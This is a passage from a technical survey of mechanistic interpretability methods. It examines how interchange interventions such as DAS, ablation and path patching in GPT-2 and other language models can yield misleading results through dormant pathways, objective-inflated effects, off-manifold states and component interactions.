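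The same construction works for a manifold. Let $x$ be a point on a weekday circle, so that each of the three hidden slots holds two coordinates. Exchanging the plane formed by an equal mix of the first two slots then transfers the weekday perfectly. The experimenter would also see a circle in that plane, because the disconnected copy is a circle. The geometry, the ablation and the interchange would all suggest that the plane matters causally, even though the network never uses it to produce the output on ordinary inputs.

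### Two directions for the order of the names

In GPT-2 small, much of the signal from the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 to the name movers is about position, meaning whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. This variable is binary, so a single direction could represent it.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn such a direction at the last token, once in the residual stream after layer 8, which includes the output of the S-inhibition heads, and once in the 3,072-dimensional hidden activation of the layer 8 MLP. This MLP lies between the heads that write the signal and the heads that read it, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task.

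The researchers tested both directions on sentences with names, objects, places and wording that they had not used in training. Each exchange used two sentences that differed only in the order of the names, such as "Mary and John" and "John and Mary", with John giving the object in both. The right answer is Mary in both sentences, but the position signal is reversed, so a successful exchange should make the model favour John. They measured how far the logit difference between Mary and John fell, as a percentage of its original value. A fall of 100% makes the two names level, and a larger fall puts John ahead.

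They also split each direction into a part that later weights can read and a part that they ignore. The MLP affects the rest of the model only through an output matrix $W$, which turns its 3,072 numbers into 768. The matrix must therefore ignore at least 2,304 dimensions, called its nullspace. If $\Delta$ is the source activation minus the base activation, exchanging the learned direction changes the MLP's output by

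$$\big(v_{ignored}\cdot\Delta + v_{read}\cdot\Delta\big)\,W v_{read}$$

The term $v_{ignored}\cdot\Delta$ plays the role of $h_1$. It normally has no effect, but the exchange writes it along a direction that later layers read.

Every direction in the residual stream is visible to some later component. The researchers therefore counted as "read" only the 192 of its 768 dimensions that the three main name movers use to form their queries.

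| What the researchers exchanged | Fall in logit difference | Preference flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its read part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its ignored part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its read part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its ignored part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

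Exchanging the activation along the MLP direction removed almost half (46.7%) of the model's preference for Mary, while exchanging the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened it. The direction's read part has a length of about 0.75 and its ignored part about 0.65, close to the equal mix in the small network. The 13.5% somewhat overstates the read part's share of the combined effect, because exchanging the read part alone rescales it to length one. If the effect is proportional to the size of the edit, correcting for this rescaling attributes about five-sixths of the 46.7% to differences in the ignored part.

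The MLP's output also behaved as expected for a dormant pathway. The researchers found the direction in the residual stream that most affects the name movers' attention. On ordinary sentences, the MLP's output along this direction depended only weakly on the order of the names. After the exchange, the dependence was strong and had the opposite sign.

The evidence for the residual-stream direction was much stronger. It kept most of its effect without the ignored part, and its cosine similarity with the direction that most affects the name movers' attention was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. When Makelov and colleagues measured what each head and MLP writes along it, only the S-inhibition heads' contributions differed with the order of the names. The location also supports this direction, because everything that earlier layers have written at this token passes through the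 residual stream, so no earlier component's signal can bypass the edit.

### Why the MLP direction exists

An MLP reads from the residual stream, so a variable present there can usually be read from the MLP's hidden activations too. The MLP's output matrix can usually write to any direction in the stream, including the one that later heads read. An MLP between two heads that communicate a variable is therefore likely to encode the variable and be able to change what the later head reads, even if the MLP takes no part in the task.

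Makelov and colleagues tested this by giving an MLP random weights, scaled so that its outputs were as large as the real MLP's. They left the real MLP in place and trained a direction in the random MLP's activations. They then exchanged activations along that direction and added the resulting change in the random MLP's output to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference more than the direction learned in the real MLP did. Finding a direction that works is therefore poor evidence that training built a representation in that layer.

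The problem also occurs in subspaces with more than one dimension. The learned 100-dimensional subspace in the MLP reduced the logit difference by 62%, while the one in the residual stream reduced it by 190%. The researchers expect dormant pathways to be common, and later studies have tested this.

### Recalling and editing facts

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They used 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, they trained a direction in one MLP layer, at the last token of the subject, so that exchanging the component along it would change the answer, for example from Paris to Rome. These exchanges had a strong effect, but it disappeared when they kept only the read part of the direction. Exchanging the whole MLP activation hardly changed the logit difference between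 the two answers. The difference between the two subjects' activations lay mostly in the ignored part, with which it had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, compared with 0.4 for the read part.

This has a consequence for fact editing, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer. A method called ROME replaces an MLP's output matrix $W$ with $W + ab^\top$, where $a$ and $b$ are vectors. This is a rank-one edit: it reads a single number from the activation, $b \cdot h$, and adds that multiple of $a$ to the output. Exchanging a direction does something very similar, since it adds $(v\cdot\Delta)\,Wv$. For one activation $h$, the two changes are identical if

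$$a = (v\cdot\Delta)\,Wv, \qquad b = \frac{h}{|h|^2}$$

because then $b \cdot h = 1$. Unlike an exchange, an edit also acts on every other token. The researchers therefore chose $b$ to disturb other activations as little as possible, and found that the edited model's predictions hardly differed from those after the exchange.

Conversely, they approximated ROME edits with interventions on a single direction, and the match was close in layers 20 to 35. They scored each intervention by the fraction of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that it achieved. Without the ignored part, every score was below 0.001.

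An edit that uses a dormant pathway can still succeed, because its purpose is to change the model. But its success in a particular layer does not show that the model stored the fact there.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) had already found a gap between locating a fact and editing it. The paper used causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's tokens until the model can no longer recall the fact. The method then restores the original activations at a few layers and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. If this locates the stored fact, editing should work best in the layers where restoration has the largest effect.

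A larger tracing effect did not predict a more successful edit across 652 facts in GPT-J. At layer 6, the default layer for ROME, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

These figures are less dramatic than they look because ROME almost always worked, which left little variation for tracing to explain. ROME achieved 99% of the possible increase at layer 6 and over 96% on average at every other layer tested except the last. Other experiments make the conclusion more convincing. Hase and colleagues tried three more editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage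 points.

They suggest that many layers could store a fact, although only some do, and that tracing and editing answer different questions. Dormant pathways would explain how editing a layer that doesn't store the fact can still change the answer. This is plausible, but Makelov and colleagues compared the interventions only by the new answer's probability and the overall change in the MLP's output. They did not check whether related facts changed as they should.

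### The case against calling it an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that these cases occur and will be common, and they praise Makelov et al. for improving the understanding of DAS. But they reject the word "illusion". They see the examples as discoveries about distributed representations, in which a network stores a variable as a pattern across many neurons instead of giving each neuron its own role. DAS is designed to find such patterns, which exchanging neurons one at a time would miss. Geiger also co-wrote the conference version of the paper he was answering.

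The reply argues that a good representation can easily overlap with the nullspace, the directions that later layers ignore. A network's inputs produce only some of the possible activations, and these can have components in the nullspace. In the small network, all hidden states lie on the line through $(1, 0, 1)$, a direction with a component that the output ignores. An experimenter should care about variation along this line because it is the variation that inputs cause.

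To show that the split into read and ignored parts can reject a good explanation, Wu and colleagues apply it to $h_3$. The output reads only the direction $(0, 2, 1)$, so

$$(0, 0, 1) = \underbrace{(0,\; -0.4,\; 0.8)}_{\text{ignored}} + \underbrace{(0,\; 0.4,\; 0.2)}_{\text{read}}$$

They calculate that exchanging the read part keeps only 20% of the effect. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, which would make $h_3$ an illusion too.

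This result depends on leaving the read part at its original length, $\sqrt{0.2}$. Exchanging a subspace properly requires a unit vector, and with that correction the output is 5, so $h_3$ passes. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but in this calculation rescaling removes it.

The correction doesn't fix the test in this network, because $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ now passes too. The output depends on a single direction, so exchanging that direction always transfers the whole output. Without rescaling, the unused direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than $h_3$ does, so the split fails to single out the unused direction either way. The split is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions and the two learned directions gave very different results.

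The reply also disputes the evidence from GPT-2:

- The MLP direction flipped the model's preference in only 4.2% of cases, although the model does the task correctly 91.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues count this as a failure to find any relevant structure, and cite accuracies of around 85% in their own work on another model.
- A percentage fall in the logit difference can be large without changing behaviour. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the fall is about 50%.
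- For factual recall, the researchers trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction need only produce the source's answer, so its success says little about how the model recalls facts in general.

The criticism of the factual experiment is fair, since a direction that works for one pair may not work for any other. The point about logits is correct in principle but applies less well here. The average logit difference was about 3.3, which makes Mary about 27 times as likely as John. Reducing that difference by 46.7% would make Mary only about 6 times as likely, a large change even though Mary stays ahead. Makelov and colleagues add that four heads write the position signal, so a single component should not be expected to reverse the answer.

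Wu and colleagues ran DAS on the same task and reached an interchange accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. No single head in layer 8 scored above zero, and the two most important heads together scored below 20%. Wu and colleagues therefore conclude that the position signal is spread across many heads and that the MLP carries hardly any of it. The two sides thus largely agree on the MLP's role in ordinary sentences.

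### Dormant or cancelling

Their underlying disagreement is about which parts of a network an explanation should treat as units. The hidden numbers in the small network look like natural units, but the coordinates can be rotated without changing the function the network computes. Makelov and colleagues show in an appendix that $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ can serve as one of three new axes. This axis carries $x$ to the output, while one of the other two is disconnected and the other is dormant.

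A different choice of axes gives a third description. The directions $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ both vary with the input, and their contributions to the output are $x$ and $-x$. Together with $h_3$, they give

$$y = x - x + x$$

On this view, the exchange changes one of two active signals that normally cancel, rather than activating a dormant pathway. Wu and colleagues see this as a case of one network supporting several valid high-level descriptions.

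Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the one true explanation of a network is hard to define and that cancellation is possible in principle, but they consider it unlikely in GPT-2's MLP. Strong signals that cancel almost exactly should be rare, yet by their argument, a successful direction should exist in nearly every MLP between two communicating heads. The random-weight experiment also shows that no learned mechanism is needed. Heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work, which is a reason not to mix their activations when choosing axes.

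No experiment on the small network could show which description is right, because the cancellation is exact for every input and all the descriptions predict the same outputs. Experiments on GPT-2 could provide evidence for one of them. If training had built two opposing signals in the MLP, some ordinary inputs might change one without the other, and the MLP's output would then affect which name the model prefers. Finding these inputs would support Wu and colleagues. If the signals cancel on all ordinary text, and random MLPs contain equally effective directions, then calling them two mechanisms doesn't help predict the model's normal behaviour.

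The claim that GPT-2 uses the MLP direction to identify the right name is easier to test, and the evidence counts against it. The MLP's output hardly varies with the order of the names, and exchanging its whole activation does not move the answer towards John. Exchanging only that direction does have an effect, so whether the direction is an "illusion" depends on whether the experimenter claims only this effect or also that the model relies on the direction.

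## Learned subspaces whose effect exceeds that of the whole state

In GPT-2, exchanging the learned direction in the residual stream lowered the logit difference between the two names by 140.7%, while exchanging the whole residual stream lowered it by 123.6%. It is odd for part of an activation to have a larger effect than the whole. The direction may isolate the name-position signal and leave out whatever interferes with it. In the preprint *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) offer another explanation, which is that the training objective rewards directions with a large effect, whether or not they isolate a signal.

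Learned subspaces often have a larger effect than the whole state. CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark by Arora and colleagues, compares methods for finding where a language model represents a grammatical feature. On this benchmark, DAS scores a median of two to three times as high as whole-state patching.

### How DAS trains a subspace

The experimenter chooses a layer, a token position, a number of dimensions $k$ and a hypothesis about which variable the subspace holds. Training starts from a random subspace $P$ and repeats four steps:

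1. Take a base input and a source input, and work out the answer $y$ that the hypothesis predicts if only the variable changes to its source value.
2. Run the network on both inputs and exchange the subspace, which turns the base activation $h$ into $h'$.
3. Let the later layers finish, and record the probability of $y$.
4. Adjust $P$ to make $y$ more probable, leaving the network's own weights unchanged.

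Over $N$ pairs, the usual objective is the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i \mid h'_i)$$

The experimenter then measures interchange accuracy on new pairs. The loss keeps falling until $y$ has a probability of 1. If the network itself gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 on the source input, a subspace that raises it to 0.9 still has a lower loss than one that leaves it at 0.8. The loss also has no term for how the network arrives at $y$.

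### Why a part can exceed the whole

Let $\Delta = h_{source} - h$ be the change that whole-state patching makes, and let $z$ be the logit of the source's answer minus that of the base's answer. If the change is small enough to treat the later layers as linear, whole-state patching changes $z$ by $w \cdot \Delta$. The vector $w$ is the gradient, which gives the rate at which $z$ changes with each coordinate of the activation. Exchanging a single direction $d$ of length one adds only $(d \cdot \Delta)\,d$ to the activation, so its effect is

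$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

For any full set of perpendicular directions $d_1, \ldots, d_n$,

$$\sum_{j} (w \cdot d_j)(d_j \cdot \Delta) = w \cdot \Delta$$

The effects of the parts therefore add up to the effect of the whole. Suppose the gradient is $(2, -1)$ and the change is $(1, 1)$. Exchanging the first coordinate raises $z$ by 2, exchanging the second lowers it by 1, and exchanging both raises it by 1. The first coordinate alone has twice the effect of the whole activation because the second cancels half of the first's effect.

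Training can do slightly better than the first coordinate. The largest effect of any single direction is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(w \cdot \Delta + |w||\Delta|\big)$$

which is 2.08 here. It belongs to the direction halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$, and the perpendicular direction has an effect of −1.08.

In this example, the second coordinate differs between the inputs and opposes the answer. An excess can also arise without this opposition. Tanyel and Ayvaz give a case with gradient $(1, 1)$ and change $(1, 0)$. Both inputs have the same second coordinate, so the whole effect of 1 comes from the first. Exchanging the direction halfway between the gradient and the change has an effect of 1.21, because it also moves the second coordinate by 0.35. Moving a coordinate that doesn't differ between the inputs is a milder form of the dormant pathway in GPT-2's MLP.

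If $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the change, the largest effect divided by the whole effect is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

When the activation difference and the output's gradient point the same way, the best direction has the same effect as the whole activation. When they are 60 degrees apart, it has 1.5 times the effect, and the ratio grows without limit as the angle approaches 90 degrees. The network and the inputs determine the range of possible effects, and the training objective determines where in that range a learned direction falls.

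### Changing only the objective

To test this, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions from the same starting points with different objectives. They began with the last layer's activation at the last token. The output depends only on this activation, so patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire prompt. They call this effect $T$. The experiment covered 1,168 combinations of model and task, using 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters.

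With cross-entropy, the learned direction's effect exceeded $T$ in 1,103 of these combinations, and the median effect for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times $T$. With a squared error that penalised any departure from $T$, the effect differed from $T$ by a median of 3.0%. An objective that matches the model's whole output distribution on the source input gave median effects of 0.91 to 1.06 times $T$.

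The geometry predicted the excess before training. On tasks with only two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, at which the formula allows an effect about 3.3 times that of the whole state. The largest effects the researchers could find were within a few percent of those predicted from the angle. In 28 combinations, the subspace trained with cross-entropy did not exceed $T$ even though some direction could have. These exceptions also fit the explanation, because in 27 of them the base answer had a typical probability below 1% to begin with, so lowering it further would barely have reduced the loss.

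A second feature that changes along with the target could in principle produce the same excess by counteracting the target's effect. Some of CausalGym's tasks on singular and plural subjects change the noun as well as its number, for example from "senators" to "minister". When the researchers changed only the number, the excess was about the same, and changing only the noun had no effect on average.

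### Effects where whole-state patching shows none

At earlier layers, information can reach the output through other tokens, so the effect of whole-state patching has to be measured at each site (one part of the sentence at one layer). In six models with up to a billion parameters, cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites.

Patching one site can understate its role if another token holds the same information. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also patched each site together with one other part of the sentence and measured how much the site added. They call the larger of the two results, chosen on separate training pairs, the effect in the best context. At 4,300 sites, this effect was not significantly positive, yet the learned direction still changed the answer. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 0.04 times $T$, but one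 in ten was at least 0.43 times $T$.

Many of these effects depend on attention. Patching the whole state changes how much later tokens attend to the patched token only to the extent that the two inputs differ in something the attention heads read. Patching a learned direction can change what the heads read by a larger amount, so that later tokens attend to the patched token much more. In one film review, patching the whole activation at the word "cherished" had an effect of 0.09 times $T$, and patching the learned direction had an effect of 0.86 times $T$. When the researchers held all later attention patterns at their original values, the effect of the learned direction also fell to 0.09 times $T$. Across the 4,300 sites, holding attention fixed removed three-quarters of the total effect.

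Changing the objective helped here only when its target changed too. Directions trained with a squared error toward $T$ still had larger effects than whole-state patching at most sites, because a single site usually produces only part of $T$. When the target was the site's own whole-state effect, the same loss produced an effect close to that target, as expected. This shows that the experimenter can set the size of a learned effect, but not that the network stores the variable along the new direction.

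### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing every learned effect with whole-state patching at the same site:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching in its best context, with a confidence interval.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of it. If the multiple is clearly above one, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective chose, and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
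3. If whole-state patching has no clear positive effect but the learned direction does, do not take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also advise repeating the exchange with attention held fixed, to see whether the effect depends on attention. The check needs no training and at most five patched runs per pair of inputs.

For GPT-2's residual-stream direction, the multiple is about 1.14. The excess should not count as evidence for the direction, but the other evidence for it remains valid. Patching the whole MLP did not move the answer towards the other name, so the MLP direction would fail the third step unless a better context revealed an effect.

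On the ten CausalGym tasks unaffected by a mix-up of token positions in the released code, DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching in all 90 comparisons. Methods whose objectives do not reward a larger effect exceeded whole-state patching in 76 of 600. DAS's lead in the published ranking is therefore poor evidence that it finds better locations. However, whole-state patching also found the path that CausalGym had inferred for one grammatical task.

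Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because the check compares only the sizes of effects. In the three-number network with a dormant pathway, the unused direction transfers the output exactly as well as the whole state, so its multiple is one and it would pass. The measurements inside real networks also cover only single directions, whereas a weekday circle needs a plane. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that, at the last layer, the excess persisted in subspaces of up to 64 dimensions.

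### Exchanges that leave the manifold

An exchange can also produce an off-distribution state by combining parts of two ordinary ones. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a filled circle of radius $r$. Taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the circle, $1.41r$ from its centre.

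The same happens on the weekday circle if a learned direction captures only one of its two coordinates. With a radius of 10, Monday is at $(10, 0)$ and Wednesday at $(-2.2, 9.7)$. Copying Monday's first coordinate into Wednesday gives $(10, 9.7)$. This point is well outside the circle, and its nearest day by angle is Tuesday, which appeared in neither input.

Grant and colleagues show that exchanging coordinates between states in a set always produces another state in the set only if the coordinates' values can occur in any combination. The only convex sets that meet this condition are boxes whose sides line up with the coordinate axes. Exchanging the whole plane that contains the weekday circle avoids invalid combinations within the plane, but can still create them between the plane and the rest of the activation. In the line-breaking task, copying a count of 120 characters into a text wrapped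 at 50 creates a combination that correctly wrapped text would not produce, even if the count lies exactly on its curve.

In language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, adding the difference between two class averages, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and exchanging a DAS subspace all moved the distribution of activations further from the natural one than two natural samples were from each other.

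Such a departure is harmless to many claims if it lies in the nullspace of the weights applied to the activation. A new combination can also be harmless when only part of a value matters. If later layers use only the sign of a number, replacing 2 with 5 leaves the answer unchanged, even if 5 never normally occurs with the rest of the activation. Whether the departure matters still depends on the claim, because an edit that leaves a layer's total output unchanged may change the individual contributions within that layer and so mislead someone studying them.

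The new state is harmful when it activates a dormant, or "hidden", pathway. Grant and colleagues build a small network with two classes, A and B, in which one hidden unit is inactive for every ordinary member of both. Adding the difference between the class averages to one member of B makes the network output A, as intended. But the normally inactive unit produces the entire score for A, while the units that usually identify A stay at zero. This edit was not trained, so hidden pathways can be activated even without DAS. In an extended version of the network, the same edit produces the intended output in one context and a third output in another.

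A partial remedy is to add a training term that draws each exchanged activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this term reduced the departure from natural activations without lowering interchange accuracy. The term penalises harmless and harmful departures alike, so it does not show which kind an experiment has produced.

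### Pathways planted on purpose

Methods for detecting hidden pathways are hard to test in an ordinary model because nobody knows which interventions use one. Liu and Chen (2026), in the preprint *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore added such pathways to GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each added unit responds only when a later layer's activation goes further in some direction than it does on any benchmark prompt, so the models' ordinary answers stay the same. An intervention that succeeds with the pathways on but fails with them off relied on them to succeed.

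The tasks were choosing "is" or "are" to match a noun, and choosing "he" or "she". Across about 1.4 million interventions, the researchers tested whether various measures could separate wrong-route successes from genuine ones. They scored each measure by how often it ranked a wrong-route success as more suspicious than a genuine one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

Two measures used the patched activation's distance from natural activations at the same site, either from the nearest one or from a flat surface fitted through its neighbours. They scored between 0.20 and 0.62. On many tasks, wrong-route successes were closer to natural activations than genuine successes were, possibly because a small change to the activation is enough to trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer by the normal route takes a larger one. Two other measures at the patched site sometimes did much better,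 but varied too much between models and tasks to be reliable.

Liu and Chen therefore looked at the later layers. Their test limits each MLP neuron at the last token to the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The results depended on the kind of pathway:

- When the pathway drove individual units outside their normal ranges, the test scored 0.82 to 1.00.
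- When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. In GPT-2, it scored 0.54 on pronouns and 0.94 on verbs.

The high scores partly result from the test's setup, since limiting an added unit that is normally silent nearly switches the pathway off. The second kind is the harder test and probably the more relevant to manifolds, where an exchange can combine values that are each normal on their own. The scores rose to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on verbs in Qwen when the later activations were first moved onto a local approximation of the natural manifold. On pronouns, the scores were still only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen.

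The benchmark also shows how DAS behaves when a hidden pathway is available. For pathways visible in individual units, the table gives the share of DAS's successes in which planted pathways supplied more than half of the preference for the answer.

| Model | Pronouns | Verbs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

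In GPT-2, DAS mostly did not use the pathways on the verb task, where the model's own signal is strong. This suggests that training uses whichever route is easier. The shares are weak evidence of how often DAS goes wrong in practice, because the researchers chose the number and strength of the pathways.

On pronouns in GPT-2, at least 98.5% of the successes of distributed alignment search (DAS) came mainly from planted pathways. Adding a penalty for unnatural activations in later layers reduced that share to under 5%, while DAS still succeeded 87 to 89% of the time. The penalty failed when the researchers barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal. DAS then succeeded less often, and at least 92% of its remaining successes on pronouns came mainly from planted pathways.

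### How often unmodified models show the same sign

Liu and Chen then applied the clamping test to the four models without planted pathways. They counted a success as suspicious if limiting the later neurons removed more than the model's typical preference for an answer. For whole-state patching, differences of averages and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in any model on any task.

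They also ran DAS with the main directions of variation excluded, to see whether it would find another route. In Pythia-6.9B, with one main direction and the ordinary DAS direction excluded, none of its 2,232 successes was suspicious. The genuine signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on verbs and 12 to 14% on pronouns were suspicious with one or four main directions excluded, all of them at the last token. These are only candidates, because the true route is unknown and later layers may respond to the clamping itself.

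The low rates are reassuring only about hidden pathways that push individual neurons out of their normal range. When the researchers applied the same threshold to models with planted pathways, it caught 80 to 94% of the wrong-route successes that did this, but at most 2.6% of those that kept every neuron within range. The test also does not cover pathways through attention, which accounted for much of the excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz found. Learned directions can therefore routinely have inflated effects even if they rarely push individual neurons out of range, so the two sets of results are compatible.

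### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS as described here looks for a flat subspace, but causal abstraction, as Geiger and colleagues formulate it, does not require one. An experimenter could first pass the activation through any reversible function $\phi$, exchange some of the resulting coordinates, and then apply $\phi^{-1}$ to return to the network's own coordinates. This may seem natural for a curved manifold. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, first released as a preprint, prove that without limits on $\phi$, the interchange test can confirm any algorithm that solves the task in any network that meets five assumptions:

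- The possible inputs can be listed, as finite strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

A map that works like a lookup table shows why this is possible. Because every input has its own activation, $\phi$ can write the input's identity into two separate coordinates. Both coordinates encode the same input on ordinary runs, but after an exchange, one encodes the base and the other the source. No ordinary input produces this combination, so $\phi^{-1}$ can map it to an activation that gives whatever answer the algorithm predicts. The exchange then succeeds because the map itself implements the algorithm, so its success is not evidence of how the network normally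 computes.

Sutter and colleagues' experiments go beyond the theorem because they include networks that cannot do the task, which is to name who receives an object. Flexible nonlinear maps trained on this task reached 100% interchange accuracy on held-out examples, even in Pythia models with random weights. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, so restricting the map to linear functions helped distinguish a network that had learned the task from one that had not.

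The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find one from limited data or that the map would work on new inputs. In one experiment with a small network, even the flexible map stayed at about 50% for one of three proposed algorithms, apparently because it was not flexible enough. Testing a map on inputs unlike its training data could reveal that it is a lookup table, but an ordinary test set may not be enough, since maps trained on random networks also succeeded on held-out examples.

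A flat subspace can contain an entire circle or helix, so these shapes do not by themselves require a nonlinear map. But Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that using a linear map does not solve the problem either, because a single direction can have a larger effect than the entire activation. They suggest requiring that the network itself produce the effect at the site, and leave open how to build this condition into the theory of causal abstraction.

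## Why the three tests disagree

In most of the conflicts so far, neither experiment was wrong. Ablation measures what a network does when the content of a subspace is removed. Interchange measures what it does when that content is replaced with content from another input, and path patching measures which connections carry the difference between two inputs. Joshi and colleagues call the quantity a method measures its estimand, and trace many failures in interpretability to a mismatch between the estimand and the claim. The three results can differ even in a circuit with only two inputs.

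### Two gates, patched in both directions

Suppose components A and B feed into component C, which determines the answer. A and B are both 1 on the original prompt and 0 on a corrupted prompt. An experimenter can restore A by copying its 1 into the corrupted run (often called denoising), or remove it by copying its 0 into the original run (noising).

If C is an OR gate, it outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, so restoring A alone repairs the output, but removing A alone doesn't change it because B is still 1. If C is an AND gate, it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so removing A alone breaks the output, but restoring A alone doesn't repair it because B is still 0. The same holds for B.

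| Gate | Original | Corrupted | Restore A | Remove A | Remove A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An experimenter who only removes single components will miss both inputs of the OR gate, and one who only restores them will miss both inputs of the AND gate. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the OR gate to backup heads and the AND gate to a head that depends on an earlier one.

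They also describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score for "Prize" when it receives both words. Removing the output of either the head or the neuron breaks the prediction. Restoring the neuron's output repairs it, but restoring the head's output doesn't, because "Peace" is still missing. The neuron's restored value contains the result of the earlier steps, so a successful restoration late in a network is little evidence of how those steps work. Steering Llama's weekday answers at layer 28 had the same limitation.

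### How much the rest of the network matters

Components of real networks rarely behave exactly like gates. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure how far a component's effect depends on the rest of the network. Let $Y(a)$ be the output on the original prompt and $Y(a')$ the output on the corrupted one. Restoring component $M$ gives $Y(a', M(a))$, and removing it gives $Y(a, M(a'))$. The interaction is the effect of removal minus the effect of restoration:

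$$\text{INT} = \big[Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))\big] - \big[Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')\big]$$

The interaction is $0 - 1 = -1$ for either input of the OR gate and $1 - 0 = 1$ for either input of the AND gate. If the later layers only add the component's contribution to everything else, the interaction is zero and both directions of patching give the same result.

Interactions are large in GPT-2 small's circuit for naming who receives an object. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. Restoring head 9.9, a name mover, raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than restoring any other head, while removing it lowered the difference by only 0.29. By contrast, all nine heads that detect the repeated name, or help detect it, ranked among the 26 most important heads when tested by removal, but only one did when tested by restoration. The corrupted prompt contains no repeated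 name, so restoring a single detector has little effect on the rest of the network.

The evidence is mixed on whether backup heads explain head 9.9's negative interaction. Three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had about the same removal effect whether or not the name movers were intact. The removal effect of another backup, head 10.2, rose from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers were gone. A negative interaction therefore shows that a component's effect depends on the rest of the network, but not which part it depends on.

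### Why distant activations interact more

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction depends on two distances and on the curvature of the later layers:

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar H\, \delta_B, \qquad |\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max\|H\|$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the difference in the component's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ is the difference in everything that bypasses the component. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the final output with respect to the activation, and $\bar H$ is its average over the states between the patched and unpatched runs.

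In the gate example, with inputs $m$ and $b$, the AND gate computes $mb$ and the OR gate computes $m + b - mb$. The mixed second derivative is 1 for AND and −1 for OR, and both inputs change by 1, so the interactions are 1 and −1. If both inputs changed by half as much, the interactions would be a quarter as large.

In GPT-2 small, restoration and removal agreed much more closely when the original and corrupted prompts were similar. Their rankings of the heads had a correlation of 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differed in one word. For the name task, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used unrelated names. The researchers also moved six heads gradually from their original to their corrupted values, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. This fits the formula, since they changed only one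 of the two distances.

The choice of values on a manifold can therefore affect whether the tests agree. On a weekday circle with a radius of 10, neighbouring days are 8.7 apart and days three steps apart are 19.5 apart. If nothing else changes, the upper bound on the interaction is more than twice as large for the distant pair. The actual interaction may be smaller, but an experiment that exchanges only neighbouring days may miss a disagreement that appears with distant ones.

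### When deletion and exchange differ without interaction

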